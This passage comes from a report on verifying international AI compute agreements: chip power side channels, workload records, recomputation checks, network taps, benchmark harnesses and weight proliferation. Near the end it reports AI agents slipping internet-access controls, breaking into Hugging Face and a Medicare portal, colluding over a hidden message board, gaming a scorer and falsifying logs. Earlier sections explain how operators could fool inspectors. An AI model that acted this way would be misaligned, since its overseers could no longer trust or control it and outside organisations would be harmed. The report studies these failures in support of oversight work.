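Measurements at the chip are more accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of the chip running 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier trained on these samples distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. Training was recognizable mainly because the chip briefly draws less power when it updates the weights. The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways. A version of the classifier prepared for disguises detected at least 99 percent of samples from three that weren't in its training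 data. It detected 48 to 88 percent of samples from the fourth, and at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule that checks for the weight update.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach, also with one H200. It recorded what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else. The check flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second samples that contained training, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours. But it depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. If the operator tampers with that recording, the check can miss training without any sign of a problem.

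Neither chip-level method would work from outside a building. Both need a sensor on the cables of individual servers, which in practice requires the owner's agreement, and nobody has shown that results from one chip carry over to 100,000. Satellites can't replace the sensors, because they take only occasional pictures and the heat leaving a building doesn't follow changes that last a second. Of these methods, only a fast meter on the main power line might work from just outside a mixed site. It would reveal that a large training run was probably under way, but not which model was being trained or how many FLOP the run used. Total energy wouldn't settle the FLOP count either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that total energy limits hidden computation only weakly, because the energy used per operation varies so much.

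### Owner, operator and user

A data center can involve three or more companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle runs the chips and OpenAI uses them. This arrangement lets an AI company get compute without paying for buildings and chips up front. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. MiniMax does all its research on rented cloud computers, so it has no research site of its own that a satellite could find.

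Even a company that develops AI may not use all the chips it owns. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an observer can't assume that all its chips are training its own model, Grok. Most AI chips don't serve a leading developer. Epoch's median estimates for the five it tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, a little over a quarter of the world's total.

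Epoch AI estimates how much compute each developer uses mostly from company disclosures and leaks. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and converts that figure to 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

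The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. OpenAI also had an interest in how its rival looked to investors. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Anthropic runs from 842,000 to 1.7 million H100e.

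Identifying who uses a particular site takes different evidence. Epoch presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user of Amazon's Indiana campus because many reports say Amazon built it for Anthropic. Epoch considers it likely, but less certain, that Anthropic is the only user of Amazon's large Mississippi site, based on the word of at least one industry analyst. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Epoch says that rental deals at other sites may be secret.

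A rental contract would settle some of this, since it normally names the customer and specifies how much capacity is reserved and for how long. Published financial filings are usually vaguer. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch is nearly sure this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but the sentence doesn't identify any building.

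Even a contract doesn't always identify the final user. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models to their own customers, and Epoch estimates that these sales used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Chips in Amazon's building may therefore be running Anthropic's model for a company named in neither the contract nor the filings.

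## How a verifiable record of workloads could be kept

An inspector can't learn from a rental contract or a power meter which model a data center produced. The operator knows, because its own software schedules every workload. The difficulty is keeping a record that a rival government can check without also obtaining the models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes probably the most complete public scheme. It covers only workloads that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months.

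### What inspectors would have to establish

The scheme requires owners and users of large clusters to declare which chips they have and what they run on them. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

1. The declared workloads took place as described.
2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. The declared sites ran nothing large that the operator left out.
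4. No large hidden sites exist.

If all four are true, every large use of AI compute followed the rules. A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of the four the inspectors check worst, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. The government could also split a violation between declared and hidden chips, so the limit for each part needs a safety margin.

The workload record has to show that the operator's declarations are true and complete. Searching for hidden sites is a separate job, and tests of a model's properties have their own limits.

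### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four points by itself, so if one failed, the others could still cover them.

| Layer | What it records | Whom inspectors must trust | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Signed statements of the code and data a chip ran | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
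| Network taps | Data passing between chips, or fingerprints of it | The builders and installers of the taps | Some hardware is on sale; the analysis is unsolved |
| Power and other sensors, plus recomputation | Electrical activity, checked against declared work | The makers of the sensors and of a separate secure cluster | Simple sensors exist; the methods are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Employees willing to take the risk | Available now |
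| Interviews | Employees' answers | Interviewers who can recognize a lie | Available now |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports | Each state's own agencies | In use now |

Security features in the chips would give the fullest view of workloads. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model. A limited version of such certificates is already open source. But inspectors would have to rely on chips that the other side certainly controls and may have designed. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's security module in 2020, even though it had a high security certification. Owners often can't repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

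Methods that rely on people need no new technology, and large AI projects have many potential informants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors and stay for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something. However, a government could give the forbidden work to a few loyal people and watch them closely, and it will need even fewer as AI takes over more of the engineering. That would weaken whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies together, so the six layers are not fully independent.

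### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Yonadav Shavit proposed the basic design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software in the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. A snapshot that didn't fit any declared run would be evidence of a violation. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If an undeclared run used 5 percent of a site's chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

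To check that a declared run is genuine, inspectors can repeat small parts of it:

1. During training, the operator regularly saves the complete state of the model, called a checkpoint. It sends the inspectors a hash of every checkpoint, and of the code and data. A hash is a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the file but changes if anyone alters it.
2. Once the inspectors have the hashes, they choose segments of the run at random. Each segment lies between two neighboring checkpoints.
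3. The operator loads the files for those segments onto a secure cluster. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, and the operator controls what information leaves. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the training in each segment and compares the result with the operator's next checkpoint.

The order of the first two steps is essential. If the operator knew which segments the inspectors would choose, it could do only those honestly and invent the rest.

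Results may still differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspectors can allow a small tolerance, or the operator can make its calculations exactly repeatable. Google used repeatable calculations to train the first Gemini models, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports that they reduce performance by about 5 percent on its systems.

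If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors repeat n of them, then:

Chance of finding a false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Suppose 100,000 H100s train a model for 90 days, and the operator divides the run into 10,000 segments of about 13 minutes. If 1 percent of the segments are false, inspectors who repeat 299 segments chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. Repeating 299 segments takes about 3 percent of the original computation, so a secure cluster of 3,000 H100s would need about 90 days to do it.

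With 100,000 shorter segments, 299 checks would take 0.3 percent of the original computation, but the operator would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes. At 15 terabytes each and $45 per terabyte, the price that Baker and colleagues use, storage would cost about $7 million for 10,000 checkpoints and $70 million for 100,000.

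Random checks are good at finding widespread fabrication but bad at finding a single false step. An operator could join the first half of one run to the second half of another, leaving only one false segment in 10,000. The 299 checks would have a 3 percent chance of finding it. Inspectors therefore also need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

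An operator could also submit code that copies finished weights out of the "training data" instead of training a model. Rerunning that code on the secure cluster would produce the same weights, so the check would not reveal the trick. To prevent this, inspectors can examine the code, require random starting weights and a random data order, and test whether each checkpoint has memorized the text the model supposedly just saw. Baker and colleagues report that experiments published in 2023 support these defenses, but they describe the tests as limited and expect that new attacks are possible. A random order is also impractical for some reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training.

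Other parts of the system have had small trials. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group, using the security features in existing chips. Researchers have tried the power sensors only on single chips. Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated the complete check on a leading company's training run.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

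A declaration can be true and still leave something out. To find omissions, inspectors would add up the chip-hours that a site had available and subtract the ones that its declared work needed:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

In 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares one training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, the run needed 208 million chip-hours, nearly all of them. But if the inspectors think a competent operator would have reached 50 percent, they can account for only 167 million. The remaining 49 million would be enough for a secret run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

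An honest operator with mediocre engineers would therefore look like a cheat. If the inspectors assumed 40 percent was fair, an operator that reached 50 could hide the secret run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help honest operators become more efficient, perhaps with payment. Inspectors could also compare the chips' power use with the pattern expected from the declared work. An operator could still pad its declarations, such as by submitting the same workload twice or including calculations it never ran, so inspectors would have to check for that too.

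Another approach is to make secret training impractical, so that less depends on the record. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, such as 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a slow link to everything else. With a limit of, for example, 10 megabytes per second, the group could still send more than two million tokens of text a second, but sending a one-terabyte update for a model with a trillion parameters would take 28 hours. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code. But it wouldn't stop all distributed training, because the compression that Covenant-72B used would cut the 28 hours to about 46 minutes.

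### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Naci Cankaya, 2026) describes a design in which the tap records the time of each message, calculates a hash of its contents, and signs both. The inspectors receive the hashes and some addressing information, while the operator keeps the messages. If the inspectors later ask about a message, the operator has to produce one that matches the hash and fits the declared workloads.

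Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data center costs, and that taps between the chips inside would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies that a data center costs $27 billion per gigawatt. For a 1 GW site, the taps on the outside cables would then cost less than $2.7 million, and the taps between chips would cost about $54 million to $405 million.

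The outer boundary is cheap to tap because relatively little data crosses it. Tapping it is also enough in principle, since every instruction to the chips and every result has to pass through it. But an operator could hide information in the exact timing of messages or in unused parts of their address labels. Equipment that rewrites the labels and evens out the timing could prevent this, but both sides would have to trust it.

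Taps inside the building would capture some of the traffic that the boundary taps missed, but they would still miss any traffic that stayed below their level of the network. A tap between racks, for example, doesn't capture traffic within a rack. One rack of Blackwell chips could do roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year without sending anything past such a tap.

Much of the hardware exists. Stock exchanges already use taps with programmable chips, and suppliers sell devices that split the light in an optical fiber so that a second party can read it. The operator could attach the same kind of splitter to the tap's output and see everything the tap sent to the inspectors. Copper cables, which are common within racks, are much harder to tap. Cankaya expects it to take at least a year before anyone could manufacture the equipment for them, and doing so would require help from the companies that make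 the switches or other networking chips.

Nobody has yet checked these figures in a large AI data center, and they come from an advocate of taps whose post invites engineers to help develop them. Cankaya's cost target is less than 5 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, so the upper estimate for taps on the inside misses the ideal. Analyzing the traffic is a bigger problem than paying for the taps. Baker and colleagues say nobody has worked out how to prove from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only its declared workload.

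### How long it would take to build

Harack concludes that rules for computing in data centers are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort (the abstract says "within a few years"). The proposed system needs special monitoring hardware in every covered site and a separate data center, verified by both sides, where they can run confidential checks. The estimate deliberately assumes difficult conditions, including efficient training across many small sites and fast progress in algorithms.

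Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think most methods need years of research before they can be used. The main exception is a secure processor that inspectors would attach to existing AI chips in a tamper-resistant enclosure. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A relies on this kind of monitoring, estimates one to two years.

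The estimates differ partly because they cover different amounts of work. Designing and testing one device takes much less time than installing a system that rival governments trust. Baker and colleagues say accurate results might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. All the estimates also assume a serious effort, and there has been little sign of one. Known funding for the secure processors was $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s. Another $2 million to $10 million was expected in 2025 for chip-based methods generally. Without much more money, work estimated to take five years could easily take ten.

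Some checks could begin before the whole system is built. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras if the host government let them in. Closer access like this can often replace technology that isn't ready, but it also lets foreigners see more.

### What happened before the record began

A system that starts in 2030 can show what the chips do from then on, but it can't by itself show what anyone trained in 2029. A state could truthfully declare all its chips while keeping an undeclared model on a few disks. One partial remedy that Baker and colleagues list is to require a declared training history for every model run at large scale. That would make it hard to use the old model widely on monitored chips, but not on hidden ones.

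Because compute grows so fast, most past computation is recent. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year and chips are equally busy throughout, 60 percent of all AI computation before 2030 will have taken place in 2029 and another 24 percent in 2028. Inspectors who reconstructed just those two years would cover 84 percent of the total, but they could still miss any particular model from before 2028. If the world has 500 million H100e at the start of 2030, the remaining 16 percent comes to about 10³⁰ FLOP at 40 percent utilization, or roughly 2,000 times what Grok 4 took to train.

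The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar task in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. After the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, it gave the agency a list of its nuclear material. Inspectors could measure everything on the list, but they also had to find out whether the list was complete. South Africa had been making highly enriched uranium since the late 1970s, and it might have kept some back. It publicly admitted the weapons program only in March 1993, more than a year after inspections began.

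They had physics on their side. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less, but it doesn't create or destroy any:

Uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

The inspectors went through years of the plant's operating records and calculated how much enriched uranium it could have made. The first results showed an apparent discrepancy, which took more work with the South Africans to explain. In 1993 the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with the plant's history and that it had found no sign of missing material. This did not prove that nothing was missing, because old measurements have errors.

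The inspectors succeeded because the production records had survived, even though South Africa had destroyed many documents about the weapons themselves. The inspectors could also question former staff and visit places that weren't on the original list. Above all, the government wanted to be believed. A government that wanted to hide a model would destroy its records and coach its staff.

AI inspectors would also lack anything like the waste uranium, because a finished computation leaves no residue to weigh. They would have to work from chip deliveries, electricity bills, cloud invoices, scheduling logs, old checkpoints and interviews. With these they could estimate how many chip-hours a company had and ask it to show how it had used them. Even a good account would leave a large gap. Suppose a company with 1.74 million H100e, OpenAI's estimated total at the end of 2025, could account for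 95 percent of one year's computing. At 40 percent utilization, the other 5 percent would be about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the training compute of Grok 4.

The gap would be smaller if companies started earlier. A company could already give hashes of its logs and checkpoints to an outside body without revealing what is in them. This would make the records much harder to rewrite once an agreement looked likely, though it wouldn't prove that the logs were complete.

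### Keeping the record until 2040

Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might need to keep users' data for only a few days if inspectors find nothing wrong. That is long enough for a routine check, but establishing in 2040 how a developer trained a model in 2030 would require keeping the code, training data and at least some checkpoints for ten years or more.

Different parties should hold the hashes and the files. Hashes take up little space and reveal little, so each government and an international body could hold a full set, which would prevent any of them from altering the record alone. The operator would keep the files, because they contain its secrets. A hash can't be used to check a file that no longer exists, so an agreement would have to treat the loss of files as a violation in itself and require whoever bought a failed company to take over its archive.

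Storage would be affordable. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data costs around 0.01 percent as much as processing it. At their prices, keeping the data for ten years on drives that last five years would cost about 0.5 percent of the processing cost, excluding security and spare copies. The operator could save money on training runs by keeping every checkpoint only until the inspectors had made their choice, and perhaps one in a hundred after that.

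Privacy is a harder problem for usage data, which may include medical records or state secrets. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they won't store their data. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and that small ones could be exempt. Inspectors could also use the hashes to choose a small random sample, and the operator would have to store only that sample.

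By 2040, inspectors may have few working chips from 2030 on which to repeat the calculations. Newer chips may round numbers differently, and one expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that imitating an AI chip on other hardware can cost around 10,000 times as much as using the original. The inspectors would do better to repeat their random segments within months of the training run and archive the signed results. They could also store a few working machines from each generation in case questions came up later.

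### How much inspectors would learn besides

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The inspections were necessary because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense and foreign policy, points out that both numbers were based on how much uncertainty each government would accept, not on science. If there had been 20 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a test, for example, inspecting three at random would have had a 15 percent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would have had a 35 percent chance. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

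The article argues that AI has a worse version of this problem. Missile silos are separate from ordinary industry, but the same cluster of chips may serve customers, permitted research and the military. Inspectors who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. They could keep the data and analyze it years later with much better AI. Better analysis would help them catch cheating but also expose more secrets, which would give the inspected country a reason to share less.

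Defenders of verification reply that inspectors can get an answer without seeing the information behind it. The secure cluster described above could hold the operator's model, rerun the chosen segments and send out only "pass" or "fail". Some AI chips also have a feature, Confidential Computing, that lets two parties run a program they have both approved on their combined encrypted data, without either seeing the other's data.

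Confidential checking protects model weights much better than it protects short secrets, such as training methods. If a dishonest inspector could smuggle 1,000 bits a second out of the secure cluster, copying a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years. A page describing a new training method has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and would take 24 seconds.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this leak. It lets the operator prove that an approved model produced a certain output without revealing the model's weights. With small models, making the proof has taken over a million times as long as the original calculation. At that rate, a site that used 0.1 percent of its compute on proofs could check one token in a billion. Each proof may also have to cover all the text that came before the token. If that text were 10,000 tokens long, the site could check only one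 token in ten trillion.

Even that might be enough to limit cheating. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce ten trillion tokens. If an operator falsely declared much more inference than that to hide a training run, it could therefore expect an inspector to ask for a proof it couldn't give. The proof software would have to be free of bugs that let an operator prove a false claim, and earlier proof systems have had such bugs.

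None of these methods hides the pattern of the checks. War on the Rocks warns that a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data. A government could reveal much less by issuing one combined report a month for all its data centers instead of one for each training run, but a rival might then learn of a violation a month late.

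## Why a record of workloads does not settle capability or use

Suppose engineers solve all of these problems, and inspectors have a complete and accurate record of every workload on every AI chip. The inspectors would know which chips trained each model, what data went into it and where the operator saved the weights, but they still wouldn't know what the model can do, who has a copy or what people use it for.

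### One model with two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general reasoning, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with one piece of test software and 99.9 percent with another on the same test. Both scores belong to the same trained model, so a record of training runs would have a single entry for both.

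The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with ordinary people, so Astra's 62.7 percent is not the share of games it solved.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the game, passes back the model's moves and determines what the model can remember between moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long.

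OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory makes such a difference, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion. The table gives the score and the cost of each run.

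| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $50,000 | 96.7%, $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,000 | 98.0%, $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,000 | 98.4%, $19,000 |
| High | 54.8%, $41,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,000 | 98.4%, $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,000 | 98.6%, $17,000 |

How much computing the model does during the test isn't a good guide to its score either. With the Standard harness, the cheapest of the six runs had the highest score. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness.

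ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with its own company's tools. The higher score is usually more relevant to assessing danger, because a person who wanted to misuse the model would choose the software that worked best. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

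A claim about capability therefore has to name the model, the tools it had, the budget and the test. Even a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence of what a model can do outside that test. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

A good score shows that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but a model may score badly only because the tester used the wrong tools. Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games, for example, but was capable of almost three times that. Programmers can also write better tools years after a model is trained, which may let it do new things without adding anything to the training record. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

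Testers can remove some of this uncertainty by reading what the model did as well as its score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how the institute studies transcripts, which contain the instructions, the model's comments and reasoning, and every tool call and its result. A tester can see from a transcript whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool broke.

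### Where the weights go

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy it in less than 15 minutes. Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each have enough memory to run it and draw about 20 kilowatts, so a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on 16.

A developer may legitimately copy its model to a rented data center abroad or publish the weights for anyone to download. A thief may also take the weights. In 2024, researchers from institutions linked to China's military described a tool called ChatBIT that they had built on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published. A perfect record of Meta's data centers would have shown how Meta trained Llama, but not that anyone had adapted it for military work in China.

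Distillation trains one model on another's answers. It doesn't require a copy of the other model's weights, and the provider's record would list it as ordinary customer use. The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic says MiniMax took from Claude would add very little to a compute total. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long and the model had 100 billion active parameters, 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization could have generated them all in about a minute. To detect distillation, investigators would have to look at who asked the questions, how many they asked and what the questions were about.

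A capability produced at one site may be used at another. If the record covered every chip in the world, inspectors could in principle follow a model between sites, but they would have to recognize it after its new owner had renamed it and trained it further. If the record covers only large clusters, it misses a copy that runs on two servers.

### A military-relevant model from 16 chips

Consequential models can also be small from the start. A Chinese satellite company used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train a model for analyzing satellite imagery, which has clear military uses. The A800 is a version of Nvidia's older A100 chip made for the Chinese market. Sixteen of them have the processing performance of about five H100s and draw roughly 10 kilowatts, including their servers. At 40 percent utilization, they perform about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train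 Grok 4.

Outsiders know the number of chips from the company's own paper. Reports have discussed the model alongside military strikes, but they don't establish that anyone used it in those strikes. To establish that, investigators would need evidence of who received the model's results and what they did with them, such as messages, targeting records or testimony from someone involved. Even a workload record covering all 16 chips would provide none of this. It could show that the company had trained a model on satellite images, but a company that maps crops might do the same.

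### Two intrusions that OpenAI was slow to notice

Operators may not even know what a model is doing on their own machines. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with software tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

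A workload record would have accurately listed a cybersecurity evaluation and the models and chips it used, but nobody could have learned of the attack from that entry.

In June, another OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized access | July 9 to 13 | June 18 |
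| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | By July 21 | September 10 |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | July 21 | September 24 |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and the evaluations soon resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

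Hugging Face itself noticed the attack and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so, according to a talk the company gave in August (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI then announced its responsibility on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

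The Medicare case took much longer to come out. OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages released by the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security staff had documented the access by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then waited until September 10 to email the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for public tips, and the agency's staff didn't see the message until the next day.

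The agency hadn't noticed the breach either. Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

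These were accidents at a company that eventually looked for and reported them. An operator that used its models for attacks on purpose would have no reason to report them.

### What the logs revealed later

Investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face attack in great detail once they knew where to look. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs the attackers had left on an outside server.

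From these actions, Hugging Face concluded that the attackers were trying to steal the test's solutions. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Two of the researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both motives fit much of the same activity, so a log of actions alone would not have been enough to decide between them.

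The transcripts also showed that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files when they should have been working separately. About 700 of them joined the attack.

In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the log to make it appear that they had run a different command. The falsifications were small and, in the cases the investigators saw, were meant to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But they show a problem for any record that relies on logs, because a hash can't reveal that an entry was false when it was written.

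Reading the logs also takes a lot of computing power. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was using around 7,000 GPUs to review about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organizations of possible incidents and expected to find more, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. An inspector given all 50 petabytes would need similar computing power or enough information to narrow the search.

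### Evaluators, witnesses and victims

Outside evaluators learn more when they can work inside the company. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so testers who wait for public products would never have examined it. Evaluators could learn from a workload record that such a model existed, and then ask to test it.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows how much an investigation's findings depend on the terms of access. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13. Their investigation left out the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their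 report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked.

One reader of the LessWrong copy of the report calls these terms "extremely restrictive" and wants investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They could then test whether a model would repeat what it did, which nobody can learn from old logs alone. METR accepts that narrower investigations can establish the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation established them for one week in July, but it wasn't designed to rule out similar incidents in other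 weeks.

Witnesses can fill some of the gaps. By late May, people at OpenAI had seen agents on the message board. An inspector who interviewed them in June might have understood the problem before the managers did. Witnesses can also explain why a company trained a model and who asked for it, details that software doesn't normally record. But they know only their own part of the work, and some may be afraid to talk.

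Reports from victims are the most direct evidence of harmful use, but they depend on the victim noticing, as Hugging Face did and the Australian agency didn't. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. The Australian government is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. Such a law would have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the eight weeks before the discovery.

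Deployment logs, which record what users asked a model to do and what it did, can connect a model to a particular use. They help only if someone keeps them where the model runs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. OpenAI's logs could show that nobody has run that copy since, but if a thief had taken another copy beforehand, only the thief would have logs of its use.

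### Limiting compute without proof of capability

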